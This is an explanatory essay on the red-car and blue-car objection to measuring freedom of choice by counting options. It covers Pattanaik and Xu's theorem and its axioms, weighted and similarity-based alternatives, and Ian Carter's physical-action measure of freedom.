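# The red-car and blue-car problem in measuring freedom of choice

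## Counting options as a measure of freedom of choice

The red-car and blue-car problem is an objection to the simplest way of measuring a person's freedom of choice, which is to count the person's options. By that measure, a choice between a red car and a blue car offers as much freedom as a choice between a red car and a train, which hardly anyone believes. The problem comes from welfare economics and social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine several considerations, or several people's preferences, into one ranking, and political philosophers also discuss it. The problem matters because the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that counting is the only rule that satisfies three conditions, each of which seems harmless on its own. Anyone who rejects counting must therefore explain which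 condition is wrong.

### Why rank menus by freedom

A menu, usually called an "opportunity set" in the literature, is a set of options from which a person can choose exactly one, and she gets whichever one she picks. Examples include the dishes offered at lunch and the careers open to a new graduate.

Economists valued menus by their indirect utility long before anyone tried to rank them by freedom. The indirect utility of a menu is the value of its best option, judged by the chooser's own preferences. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) showed what this measure leaves out, using the example of a budget set, the menu of all the bundles of goods that a consumer can afford. Suppose that every bundle is removed except the one she was going to buy. She still buys it, so her indirect utility is unchanged, and on the standard theory she is exactly as well off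 as before, though she no longer has any choice.

Sen takes the standard view seriously. Choice plainly has instrumental value, because a bigger menu may contain a better best option. He asks whether choice also has intrinsic value, meaning value as an end, apart from what the person ends up with. His most persuasive case is fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves for want of food both go without eating, but only the first could have eaten. If someone took away her food, her diet would stay the same, but she would no longer be fasting. She would therefore have lost something by losing an option she was never going to take.

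Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, makes a similar point with the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one setting it is the only career open to her, while in another she picks it from many attractive occupations. Her indirect utility is the same in both settings, but Foster takes her to have more freedom in the second.

These cases show that an option can matter to someone who does not take it, but not that every option does. Nobody would call it fasting if the only alternative to going hungry had been a plate of gravel, and the careers that Jill turns down are ones a person might want. Showing that more options mean more freedom therefore requires a further argument.

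*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) collects several reasons to value choice apart from the utility it produces. John Stuart Mill argued that choosing develops a person's faculties, and Robert Nozick that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to a plan of their own. A person may also want a large menu because she does not yet know what she will prefer when she chooses, but this reason still depends on her future preferences.

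Pattanaik and Xu wanted to measure only the intrinsic value of freedom. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) reports in *Freedom of choice* that they thought this value should not depend on how much utility the options would bring, and so they left preferences out of the ranking. A score that included preferences could rise because the best option got better, and it would then be hard to tell how much of the rise came from freedom. Leaving preferences out also fits Sen's insistence on distinguishing the extent of a person's freedom from the importance of that freedom to her well-being. Losing an option can reduce the extent of her freedom without changing its importance to her well-being.

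Counting options ignores the reason why an option is absent, as well as ignoring preferences. Barberà and colleagues compare a man who cannot become a footballer because the state bars black players with a man who cannot become one because of a physical handicap. One could argue that the first has lost more freedom. Yet the two men may have the same careers on their menus, and any ranking of menus would then treat them as equally free.

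### The three axioms

A freedom ranking is a relation between menus. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same. Pattanaik and Xu consider finite, nonempty menus. Before adding their three axioms, they require the ranking to be reflexive, so that every menu offers at least as much freedom as itself, and transitive, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C together give A ≽ C. They do not assume that the ranking can compare every pair of menus.

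No-choice indifference is the axiom that any two single-option menus offer equal freedom of choice: {x} ~ {y} for all x and y. If teaching is the only career open to Jill, she has as much freedom of choice as she would if engineering were the only one, because in either case she has no choice at all. Jill might detest teaching, but that affects how good her option is, not how much freedom of choice she has. Jones and Sugden (1982) introduced the axiom in *Evaluating choice*, eight years before Pattanaik and Xu arrived at it independently.

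Sen rejects this axiom. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, he compares being allowed only to walk home with being allowed only to hop home on one leg, and finds it absurd to say that his "effective freedom" is the same in both cases. A defender of the axiom can answer that walking is the better option, but that someone who can only walk still has nothing to choose between. Much depends on what "effective" means. Sen is surely right if the ranking is meant to measure how much a person's freedom is worth to her, but his example does not refute the axiom as a claim about how much choice she has.

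Strict monotonicity is the axiom that a menu of two distinct options offers more freedom than either option alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Jill has more freedom if she can teach or be an engineer than if she can only teach, because a single option gives her no choice. The axiom covers only the step from one option to two, but it is demanding because freedom has to rise whatever the second option is like. The second option could be a career Jill would never consider, or the same teaching job in the classroom next door.

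Independence is the axiom that adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they rank. Formally, if x is on neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, where A ∪ {x} is the menu A with x added. The intuition is that an addition common to both menus should not affect the comparison. For example, if Jill has at least as much freedom with teaching and engineering as with nursing alone, this should still be true when a career in law is added to both menus. The axiom also works in reverse, so removing a shared option from both menus leaves their ranking unchanged. Because it holds in both directions, it preserves both ties and strict rankings.

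### The theorem and its proof

The counting rule, also called the cardinality rule, ranks menus by their number of options, so A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B. Pattanaik and Xu proved that it is the only reflexive and transitive ranking that satisfies no-choice indifference, strict monotonicity and independence.

Counting satisfies the axioms because all single-option menus have one option each, two is more than one, and adding one to each of two numbers does not change which is larger. The rest of the proof must show that any ranking that satisfies the axioms agrees with the count. A simple starting case is two menus with no options in common, {a, b} and {c, d}.

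1. By no-choice indifference, {a} ~ {c}. Add b to both sides. By independence, {a, b} ~ {b, c}.
2. By no-choice indifference again, {b} ~ {d}. Add c to both sides. By independence, {b, c} ~ {c, d}.
3. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}.

Nobody had to know what the four options were. They could be four careers, or three careers and a holiday.

The same method works for menus of any size. If a menu contains a but not d, replacing a with d produces a menu that ties with the original. To show this, we start from {a} ~ {d} and add the menu's other options to both sides, one at a time. Each option is new to both sides, so independence preserves the tie at every step. A series of such swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size by replacing, one by one, the options the two do not share. By transitivity, all menus of equal size therefore offer equal freedom.

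It remains to show that larger menus offer more freedom. Strict monotonicity covers only the addition of a second option, {a, b} ≻ {a}. Adding c to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}, so a person who has a and c gains freedom when she also gets b. The same argument works for any larger menu. Let a be one of its members and b a new option. Adding the menu's other members to both sides of {a, b} ≻ {a} shows that the menu offers more freedom with b than without it. Each added option therefore raises freedom, however many the menu already has.

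Together, these two results imply the counting rule. Suppose A has five options and B has three. Any three of A's options form a menu that ties with B, because the two are the same size. Adding back A's other two options one at a time raises freedom each time, so A ≻ B. The same argument ranks any two finite menus, so Pattanaik and Xu did not need to assume comparability. Barberà and colleagues point out that reflexivity was not needed either, because transitivity and the three axioms are enough.

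### What counting takes for granted

Pattanaik and Xu did not offer the rule as a good measure of freedom. The summary of their paper calls it "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded the theorem as a sort of impossibility result. A strict impossibility theorem shows that no rule meets a set of attractive conditions. Here one rule does meet them, but Pattanaik and Xu thought it so crude that at least one of the conditions must be dropped. They proposed dropping independence, because of the example of the two cars and the train.

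Other writers seriously propose counting as a measure of freedom. The philosopher Hillel Steiner, whose work Barberà and colleagues describe, starts from a fixed list of actions and divides the number a person is free to take by the total. Someone free to take six of ten listed actions scores 0.6. As long as the list stays the same, this index ranks people in the same order as a plain count. Steiner defends it against a range of objections.

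Counting gives every option the same weight. Klemisch-Ahlert traces this to no-choice indifference by letting the weights differ. For example, engineering could have a weight of 3, teaching 2 and nursing 1, with each menu scored by the sum of its options' weights. Adding an option always raises the score, and adding the same option to two menus raises both scores by the same amount, so strict monotonicity and independence both hold. No-choice indifference fails, because {engineering} scores higher than {teaching}. Restoring it requires all the weights to be equal, which makes the score equivalent to a count. She wants unequal weights because an option that involves starvation and the loss of basic liberties should not add as much to a person's freedom as one that secures both food and liberty. But an option's weight stays the same whatever else is on the menu, so it can be lowered because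 the option is bad but not because the option is redundant.

Foster reaches a similar diagnosis by weakening the other two axioms in turn. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the axioms allow one more ranking, on which all menus offer equal freedom. If independence is also limited to adding options, and no longer covers removing them, the axioms allow a family of capped counts as well. With a cap of three, for example, freedom increases up to the third option and then stays the same, so a menu of three ties with a menu of three hundred. All of these rankings depend only on menu size, and Foster concludes that no-choice indifference is the key axiom. He also views the theorem more favorably than Pattanaik and Xu did, since there is little one can do except count options when no information distinguishes them.

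That defence is fair when information about similarity is missing, but people usually know that some options are more alike than others. Van Hees makes precise what counting implies about similarity. Van Hees assumes that the distance between any two options can be measured, and that it is greater the more they differ. A second assumption is that, when neither x nor y is on a menu, adding x gives at least as much freedom as adding y exactly when x is at least as far from the menu as y is. Under the counting rule, both additions always give the same amount of freedom, so x and y must be equally far from the menu, whatever they are.

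For menus with a single option, this means that teaching must be exactly as dissimilar to engineering as it is to nursing or professional football. The same holds for every other career, and dissimilarity is symmetric, so all pairs of distinct options must be equally dissimilar.

The result applies only to someone who accepts both the counting rule and the idea that freedom should respond to distance in this way. Van Hees found that this idea leads to impossibilities of its own once distances are allowed to vary. He also notes that the philosopher Ian Carter denies that the diversity of a person's options, how much they differ from one another, affects her freedom. Someone who agrees with Carter can keep counting options without assuming anything about distances.

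## The example of two cars and a train

The example that led Pattanaik and Xu to turn against their own rule is about ways of making a journey. One traveller can only take the train, and another can only drive a blue car. Someone then offers each of them a red car as well. Van Hees sets out the argument in steps:

1. By no-choice indifference, the train alone offers as much freedom of choice as the blue car alone: {train} ~ {blue car}.
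2. By independence, adding the red car to both menus preserves the tie: {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}.
3. Yet a choice between a train and a car plainly offers more freedom than a choice between two cars of different colours: {train, red car} ≻ {blue car, red car}.

The two menus cannot offer both equal and unequal freedom, so we must reject at least one of no-choice indifference, independence, and the judgement that the train and the car offer more freedom than the two cars.

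The argument needs much weaker assumptions than the full theorem. It applies two axioms once each, without transitivity or strict monotonicity, so denying that a second option always adds freedom does not avoid the conclusion. Foster's capped counts do not avoid it either, since they rank any two menus of the same size equally.

### Which step to reject

Pattanaik and Xu give up independence, for a reason that van Hees states in general terms. Suppose menus A and B offer equal freedom, and a new option x differs greatly from everything on A but is almost identical to something on B. Adding x to A should then increase freedom more than adding it to B, but independence rules this out. In the example, the red car gives the train passenger a second way to travel, but it gives the driver of the blue car only another car.

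Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, respond to the problem in the same way. They are willing to grant that someone who has to drive a blue car is exactly as free as someone who has to go by train, but they deny that the two are still equally free once each can also take the red car.

Sen thinks the trouble lies deeper, in a framework that leaves out the traveller's preferences altogether, so that repairing independence would not be enough.

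The remaining way out is to reject the judgement about the two menus, as van Hees's description of Carter suggests. That description should be read with care, because Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, hopes to settle the dispute by separating freedom from freedom of choice. According to Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Carter's measure also usually gives a person more freedom when her possible actions are varied. Denying the judgement outright would conflict with both main camps in the debate over measuring overall freedom, since Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, reports that both accept that they must accommodate it.

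No-choice indifference also has firm defenders. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that two single-option menus cannot differ in the value of the freedom of choice they offer, because neither offers any. Cote goes further and treats the axiom as more certain than any theory of freedom that conflicts with it. Independence has no comparable support, and the example undermines the intuition behind it, because adding the red car to both menus changes how they compare.

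### Substitution and padding

Two complaints about counting options are easily confused. One, the substitution complaint, compares menus of equal size. Suppose a traveller can choose between a train and a red car, and then a blue car replaces the train. She still has two options, so the count is unchanged, but she has lost her only alternative to driving.

The padding complaint is about menus of different sizes. Suppose one person can choose among a hundred shades of one car model, and another can choose a car, a train or a bicycle. Counting options ranks the hundred shades far above the three ways to travel, and each added shade widens the gap.

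A ranking can meet either complaint without meeting the other. One that counts options first and uses their variety only to break ties correctly puts the train and the red car above the two cars, but it still puts a hundred shades above a car, a train and a bicycle. Klemisch-Ahlert studies combinations of this kind, in which either the number of options or their range decides and the other criterion breaks ties. A ranking that only counts options, up to a maximum of three, no longer puts the hundred shades above the three ways to travel. It does rank them equally, which is still wrong, and the two cars still tie with the car and the train.

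The difference matters because padding also raises doubts about strict monotonicity, while the substitution complaint does not. If a blue car is added to a menu containing only a red car, strict monotonicity implies that {red car, blue car} ≻ {red car}, so freedom increases because of a difference in color. Independence then guarantees another increase for each further shade, up to the hundredth. Dropping independence removes the guarantee for the third and later shades, but strict monotonicity still guarantees an increase for the second.

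A defender of strict monotonicity can reply that adding a car of another colour does increase freedom slightly, because some people care what colour their car is. If independence is dropped, the increases need not be equal either. Suppose the second shade added a tenth of what a train would add, the third a hundredth, and so on. All the extra shades together would then add less than an eighth of what a train would add. Freedom would rise with every shade, but a car in any number of shades would still offer less freedom than a car and a train.

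This reply works less well when the difference between two options does not matter to anyone. Suppose that the second car differs from the first only in its serial number. Strict monotonicity still requires freedom to rise when the second car is added, and here even a tiny rise seems too much. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, describe a ranking that gives up the axiom for such cases. When x and y are similar, {x, y} offers no more diversity than {x} under this ranking.

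Sen discusses a similar example in a passage that Gustafsson quotes. A person who can have one car gets the chance to have another much like it, except that the gearbox is defective. Sen thinks she could reasonably say that her opportunities have not strictly expanded, because she could not do any better than before. That reason would apply equally if the new option were a broken bicycle, so it depends on the second car being worse than the first, not on the two being similar. It therefore does not apply to the blue car, which is no worse than the red one.

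Gustafsson also concedes that the amount of freedom of choice may increase "in some trivial sense" when a clearly inferior option is added, even though the intrinsic value of that freedom does not. A defender of strict monotonicity could say the same about the car with the different serial number. The axiom would then hold for amounts of freedom, but those amounts would be less interesting. Someone who is moved only by the substitution complaint does not have to accept this, since she can drop independence alone.

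### Why unequal weights do not help

Counting gives a train and a car equal weight, so one natural response is to weight them differently. Klemisch-Ahlert's weighted sums allow this by dropping no-choice indifference. Suppose a train has a weight of 3 and a car of any colour has a weight of 2. The menu with the train and the red car then scores 5, and the menu with the blue car and the red car scores 4, so the menu with the train ranks higher, as it should.

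The menu with the train wins for the wrong reason, which is that the train has a greater weight than the blue car. Write w(x) for the weight of option x. We are comparing w(train) + w(red car) with w(blue car) + w(red car). The weight of the red car cancels, which leaves w(train) against w(blue car). The similarity between the two cars therefore has no effect on the result, which would be the same if both menus contained a bicycle instead of the red car.

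Adding a second train to the example shows the mistake. Suppose a green train and a yellow train run on the same line at the same times.

| Menu | Weighted score | Ways to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Green train, red car | 3 + 2 = 5 | Train or car |
| Blue car, red car | 2 + 2 = 4 | Car only |
| Green train, yellow train | 3 + 3 = 6 | Train only |
| Blue car, yellow train | 2 + 3 = 5 | Train or car |

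The weights now rank two near-identical trains above a train and a car. Giving cars more weight than trains would correct this comparison but get the earlier one wrong, and giving them equal weight would make both comparisons ties. To get both right, the green train would have to weigh both more and less than the blue car.

The same problem arises for rankings that are not based on sums. Independence lets us remove a shared option as well as add one. If {green train, red car} ≻ {blue car, red car}, removing the red car gives {green train} ≻ {blue car}. If {blue car, yellow train} ≻ {green train, yellow train}, removing the yellow train gives {blue car} ≻ {green train}. These results contradict each other, and we reached them without using no-choice indifference. Any ranking that satisfies independence must therefore get at least one of the two cases wrong, so giving up no-choice indifference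 does not answer the objection. This seems to me the best reason for thinking that Pattanaik and Xu were right to blame independence.

Klemisch-Ahlert proves that, without no-choice indifference, the other two axioms settle the ranking of two menus only when one contains the other. This helps to explain why weights looked promising. Neither {train, red car} nor {blue car, red car} contains the other, so someone choosing weights can rank them either way. But she cannot choose weights that also give the right answer about the trains.

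Adding a second train also shows that people do not favour the menu with the train in the original example because they think trains are better than cars, or at least more important to a person's freedom. If that were their reason, they would also favour two trains over a train and a car, but they do not.

Thomas Aquinas made a similar point in the thirteenth century. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, quote his remark that an angel is more valuable than a stone, but that it does not follow that two angels are more valuable than an angel and a stone. It does follow if the value of a set is the sum of its members' weights. If an angel is worth 10 and a stone 1, two angels are worth 20 and an angel and a stone are worth 11, and any other weights that favour the angel give the same order.

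Aquinas made the remark in his commentary on the *Sentences*. In the longer extract in First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference*, he argues that the perfection of a universe depends on the diversity of natures in it, not on how many individuals share a single nature, so a universe of angels and other things is better than one with only angels.

The worth of two things together need not equal the sum of what each is worth alone. Aquinas made this point about the goodness of a universe, but it also applies to the freedom a menu offers. The two cases differ in that a universe contains all its angels and stones at once, whereas a person choosing from a menu ends up with one thing and may not care to have a stone among the options.

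Baum and Owe (2024) extend this idea in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*. They suggest that an angel and a stone may be better than an angel and a deity, even though a deity is grander than a stone, because angels and deities are more alike.

### What an added option is worth

Weights are assigned to options one at a time, but similarity is a relation between options. Baum and Owe observe that an object has its own height but not its own diversity. It makes no sense to ask how diverse a single frog is (unless one means the microorganisms in its gut), but one can ask how diverse a frog and a human are. In the same way, the red car is a near-duplicate only when the blue car is also an option.

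The value of an added option must therefore depend on which options are already available. Bossert and colleagues illustrate this with a new left-wing party. In one country, voters already have a centrist party and four very similar right-wing parties. In another, they have a centrist party and four left-wing parties that are each very close to the new one. The new party greatly widens the political choice in the first country and hardly changes it in the second. Yet both countries go from five parties to six, so counting options gives both additions the same value. Assigning the new party a fixed weight, large or small, would also value them equally.

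The hundred shades of car show that no fixed weight is right, because the red car should have a large weight when it is the first car on the menu and a very small one when it is the hundredth. Suppose we shrink the weight of each shade to 0.03 to stop extra shades from padding the score, so that all hundred together weigh 3, as much as one train. A traveller with a train and a single red car then scores 3.03, barely more than with the train alone, although the red car is her only car.

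In a later survey chapter, *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe state a general condition of this kind, called submodularity. An option should add at least as much diversity to a menu as to any larger menu that contains the smaller one, so adding diversity gets harder as a menu grows. Weighted sums only just satisfy this condition, since the amount an option adds never changes.

Submodularity is still not enough to answer the objection. A count of options capped at three is also submodular, because each new option adds one until the cap and nothing afterwards. Yet this count rises by the same amount whether the red car is added to a train or to a blue car. An option has to add less because a similar option is already on the menu, not merely because the menu is longer. A ranking can meet this requirement only if it uses information about which options are alike. Pattanaik and Xu acknowledged, in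 a sentence Klemisch-Ahlert quotes, that their formal structure contained no such information.

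## When a difference between two options matters

Any two options are alike in some ways and different in others. A red car and a blue car differ in colour, registration number and where they stand in the car park. A car and a train both have wheels, and both will get a traveller to town. So anyone who wants to supply the information that Pattanaik and Xu left out first has to decide which differences count.

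### Four readings of "no relevant difference"

Someone who says that there is no relevant difference between the two cars could mean any of four things:

- Indistinguishability: nobody can tell the options apart.
- Same purpose: the options do the same job.
- Indifference: the chooser does not care which one she gets.
- Reasonable indifference: no reasonable person would care which one she got.

These readings give different results in cases where colour matters. Suppose a commuter who doesn't care about colour can take a red car or a blue one. An undertaker can use a black hearse or a bright red one. A football fan can drive to the match in a car of her own team's colour or the rival team's. A driver who ignores politics can take a red car or a blue one, until the government bans red because it is the opposition's colour. The table shows whether the two colours are relevantly different on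 each reading.

| Reading | Commuter | Undertaker | Fan | Driver facing the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same purpose | No | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | No |
| Indifference | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasonable indifference | Yes, strictly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Intuitively, colour hardly matters to the commuter's freedom but does matter to the freedom of the other three. None of the readings gives quite this result.

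Treating two options as one only when they are indistinguishable is too narrow a test. It gives the right answer for the undertaker, the fan and the ban, but only because it counts every visible difference, so it also counts the red car and the blue car as two full options. At most, it merges cars that differ only in a serial number nobody checks.

The same-purpose reading handles the commuter's case better, since either car will get her to work. But its verdict depends on how we describe the purpose. If the undertaker's purpose is to carry a coffin to the cemetery, either hearse will do, but if it is to hold a dignified funeral, the red one probably won't. Similarly, if the commuter's purpose is just to get to work, the train and the car are also duplicates, and we can no longer say that a train adds more freedom than a second car, which was the objection to counting. To keep that objection,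 we would have to describe purposes narrowly enough to separate trains from cars but broadly enough not to separate red from blue, which seems hard to do without already knowing which differences matter.

People can tell two options apart without having a reason to. Chiodo (2026) illustrates this in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* with a classroom exercise in which he asks three volunteers at a lecture in Cambridge to choose a pen each. He offers one volunteer a single black pen, another two black pens, and the third a red pen and a blue pen. The audience then votes on whether each volunteer had a choice. Most students say that the volunteer with one pen did not and that the volunteer with the coloured pens did, but they split roughly evenly on the volunteer with two black pens. The volunteers then write their initials, which all come out black because Chiodo has put black cartridges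 in the coloured pens.

Chiodo uses the pens to distinguish three kinds of choice. Two identical black pens give a numerical choice, which requires only more than one option. The red and blue pens give a distinguishable choice, because they differ, though not in a way that affects what they are for. A meaningful choice requires options that lead to different outcomes, given the reason for choosing. Pens that wrote in different colours would have provided a meaningful choice, but nobody in the exercise gets one.

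The commuter's two cars are like the pens with coloured casings. But whether a choice is meaningful depends on the reason for making it, and someone who wanted a pen to match her notebook would have had a meaningful choice. The students' discussion is also a problem for the view that duplicates add nothing. They quickly agreed that two black pens gave more choice than one, though they could not agree on whether two black pens gave any choice. Some suggested that one pen might have more ink, so they may not have accepted that the pens were identical.

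On the indifference reading, the chooser decides which purposes matter, which gives the right result for the undertaker and the fan. But people can be indifferent between very different things. If a traveller enjoys driving and train journeys equally, the train is still not a near-duplicate of the car. The ban is also a problem, because the reading implies that the driver, who would have been just as happy in a blue car, has lost nothing relevant. Yet she has lost a way of showing support for the opposition, and whether she had that option does not seem to depend on whether she would have used it.

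Reasonable indifference handles the ban, because plenty of reasonable people care about showing their politics. Plenty of reasonable people also care what colour their car is, though, so the commuter's two cars count as different, and a yes-or-no test cannot show that they differ less than a car and a train do. Cote suggests a measure that comes in degrees. Two options are more dissimilar the more likely it is that a given person would not be indifferent between them, or the stronger we would expect her preference to be. A car and a train would then differ a lot and two colours only a little. But a sound car and the same car with failing brakes would differ enormously, since nearly everyone strongly prefers the sound one, and adding the dangerous car hardly widens anyone's choice. (Economists who work with potential preferences, the range of preferences a person might have, develop the idea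 further.)

### How finely to divide the options

Counting also gives different results depending on what we treat as an option, even before we consider similarity. Suppose Ann can take a red car or a blue car but has to leave at 9.00, while Ben has only one car but can leave at any minute from 9.00 to 9.59. If we count cars, Ann has two options and Ben has one. If we count combinations of car and departure time, Ann still has two but Ben has sixty, so the ranking reverses even though neither of them can do anything new.

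Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, calls this the individuation problem. He compares a choice between a red and a yellow gummy bear with a choice between a small and a large packet of gummy bears. Each menu has two items, but it would be strange to conclude that the menus offer equal freedom. Schmidt says we should at least describe the items on both menus in the same way, but points out that the ranking can still depend on which way of describing them we pick. Ann and Ben are an example of this, because both methods treat them alike.

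Defenders of counting can also deal with the two cars easily by redescribing the options. If the options are modes of transport, a red car and a blue car count as one option, while a car and a train count as two. The counting rule then gives the right answer, and all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms can stay. But defenders must still judge which differences are relevant. They now do this when listing the options, where no axiom governs the judgement, instead of in the ranking.

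According to Cote, Pattanaik and Xu accept in later work that the most useful way to specify options may depend on the context. Someone who studies free speech, for example, may care only whether a person can criticise the government, not how many different sentences she can utter. Cote grants that a description chosen in this way depends on values. Such a description also makes the red car either a full option or no option, when it is natural to say that it adds a little freedom. Formal methods that group similar options start from the same idea and have the same problem.

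### Traffic lights and purposes

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that we cannot compare amounts of freedom without judging how much different freedoms matter. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights per head. Only a minority of people in Britain worshipped in public, whereas almost everyone had to stop at traffic lights, often several times a day. Traffic lights therefore probably restricted more acts than a ban on public worship would. A defender of the Albanian regime could use this to argue that Albania was the freer country. Taylor thought the conclusion absurd, because worship is central to some people's lives in a way that driving through a junction without stopping is not.

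The example concerns importance rather than similarity, and the case of the two trains showed that weighting options by importance does not solve the problem of the two cars. But Taylor's view involves more than weights. As Cote explains it, freedom matters because people have purposes, and an option adds to a person's freedom only if it lets her pursue an additional one. The red car adds to the freedom of someone who has only a train, because it lets her drive, but not to the freedom of someone who already has a blue car. An option's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the menu, as it should. However, someone must decide what counts as a separate purpose, the same difficulty that the train and the car raised for the same-purpose reading.

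### Carter's measure of freedom without values

Ian Carter, the most prominent opponent of this approach, thinks it confuses how much freedom people have with how much their particular freedoms are worth. On his view, Albanians may have lost a freedom of great value, but we cannot infer from its value how large a share of their freedom it was.

*Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), an interview, discusses Carter's reason for separating how much freedom a person has from how good her options are. Carter believes that freedom is valuable as such, and not only as the freedom to do this or that. A prisoner who is suddenly released, for example, may be overjoyed without having anything particular in mind to do. If freedom has this sort of value, it makes sense to ask how much of it a person has, and the answer cannot just be a tally of how good her options are. Otherwise talk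 of "more freedom" becomes redundant. If worship is important, that is already a reason to permit it, and it adds nothing to say that permitting it also increases freedom. Garnett also discusses the political need for a neutral way of assessing when someone has become worse off with respect to liberty.

Carter therefore measures freedom by the quantity of physical action open to a person. Cote and Schmidt explain how the measure works:

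1. An action is a bodily movement, however many ways there are to describe it. Schmidt quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm, works a pump, refills a water supply and poisons the people who drink from it. For Carter the man performs one action, not four.
2. Carter divides space and time into small units of equal size, so that a person has a finite number of possible movements. The same grid applies to everyone, and nobody gains freedom because someone described her options in more detail.
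3. An action has more weight the more space and time its foreseeable effects cover. If clapping my hands would start an avalanche and clapping yours would not, my clap counts for more.
4. Where two actions would have the same effects, Carter counts the overlap only once. Firing a gun with the left hand or the right may send the same bullet along the same path.
5. The final score compares the action open to a person with the total of what is open to her and what others prevent. It also takes account of which actions are "compossible", meaning that she can perform them together.

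A return journey shows the reason for looking at combinations. Suppose someone has three ways of travelling out and three ways of travelling back. If she has to return the way she came, she can make three round trips. If she can return by any of the three, she can make nine. Counting single journeys gives six in both cases. Schmidt uses an example with this structure to show why counting actions one at a time misses this difference.

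Carter accounts for variety through the overlap between options. He considers a shopper with 21 brands of detergent, who does not seem to have much more freedom than a shopper with seven types. He answers that the brands are many ways of doing the same thing, because much the same events will follow whichever one she picks. Likewise, a red car and a blue car would take a traveller along the same road to the same place, whereas a train would take her along a different route. A train and a car therefore offer more freedom than the two cars. This conclusion doesn't require a judgement that colour is unimportant, because colour makes very little physical difference.

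This elegant answer also implies that a near-duplicate option adds a little to a person's freedom. Carter therefore need not say that someone can gain a freedom, lose none and be exactly as free as before. Shnayderman agrees with him on that point but rejects the rest of his account of variety.

One objection to Carter's view is that an undertaker would gain almost no freedom from being able to choose between a red hearse and a black one, however much the family cares about the color, because both follow the same route to the same cemetery. Carter can reply that the choice matters a great deal for reasons other than the amount of freedom it adds. He has to say something similar about speech, since speaking takes only small movements of the throat. Schmidt reports that Carter admits that freedom of speech does not in itself add significantly to a person's overall freedom, though it may help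 her gain or protect other freedoms.

### Freedom without freedom of choice

In 2004 Carter argued that economists and philosophers had either ignored the distinction between freedom and freedom of choice or drawn it wrongly. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and one can increase while the other does not. Someone who can only take the train is free to take it, but she has no choice about how to travel. According to Cote, Carter holds that freedom depends partly on what others prevent a person from doing, while freedom of choice depends only on what she can do. A driver who can have only a blue car has the same options whether the government forbids red cars or the factory never makes them, but only the government has prevented her from driving a red one.

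Carter says in the interview with Costella that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms conflated freedom, choice and freedom of choice. In Sen's example, someone who can only walk home may well have more freedom than someone who can only hop home, although neither has any freedom of choice. No-choice indifference can therefore be true of freedom of choice but false of freedom.

The distinction is less helpful for the problem of the two cars. If the argument is about overall freedom, its first step fails, because a traveller who can only take the train may be freer, or less free, than one who can only drive the blue car. But if it is about freedom of choice, the argument still works, and independence must still be rejected. Carter's own measure of overall freedom also violates independence, since the red car adds less freedom where its effects overlap with those of a blue car.

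### Whether physical overlap tracks variety

Carter's solution works only if options that overlap physically are also the ones that seem alike. Cote gives examples where this fails. Meals at two pizzerias at opposite ends of a city seem alike but barely overlap, because the diner would be in a different place, on a different chair, using different cutlery. A Thai restaurant and a Korean one next door to each other may overlap more, yet they plainly offer more variety. Watching a film, playing chess and marking essays on a computer are very different activities, but they involve much the same movements in the same place.

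The same thing can happen with the cars if the blue car takes the coast road and the red car takes a mountain road that runs beside the railway. Measured by physical overlap, the red car is then closer to the train than to the blue car. A defender of this measure could rightly say that the two roads add variety, but it would be odd if moving the railway line could make a car and a train near-duplicates.

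Matthew Kramer found a different fault, in the way Carter counts combinations. In Schmidt's version of the example, one person can cycle to a swimming pool by either of two routes. Another can cycle to the pool by one route, or go to a leisure centre and play laser games. The second person's options are more varied, but both people have two combinations of journey and activity, so Carter's method counts them as equally free. Schmidt proposes dividing time into short segments and adding up the combinations in each. Suppose that both people go home afterwards. Each still has two combinations of journey and activity, but the first person has only one combination of activity and going home, while the second has two. The first person's total is therefore three and the second's is four, which reflects the greater variety of the second person's options.

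The repair works because the pool and the leisure centre are different destinations, whereas every traveller in the car example ends up in the same place. A traveller with two cars has two combinations of journey and arrival and one combination of arrival and whatever follows, for a total of three. A traveller with a train and a car also scores three, unless having a car in town makes something possible later that arriving by train does not. Schmidt's method improves the count for other cases but does not solve this one on its own.

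Carter has suggested that Kramer's objection may count against his formula but not against the theory behind it. Shnayderman's 2016 critique targets the theory. He argues that options are diverse to the degree that they differ significantly, and that significance is a matter of value. Carter has to show that physical differences can account for diversity just as well. He concedes that his approach cannot deal with G. A. Cohen's example involving the English seaside town of Clacton and the Bahamas, though he thinks it deals with others. Shnayderman sees no obvious physical difference between the cases that would justify treating them differently. Pointing out that the Bahamas are bigger doesn't help, because the example is just as forceful if the two places are the same size.

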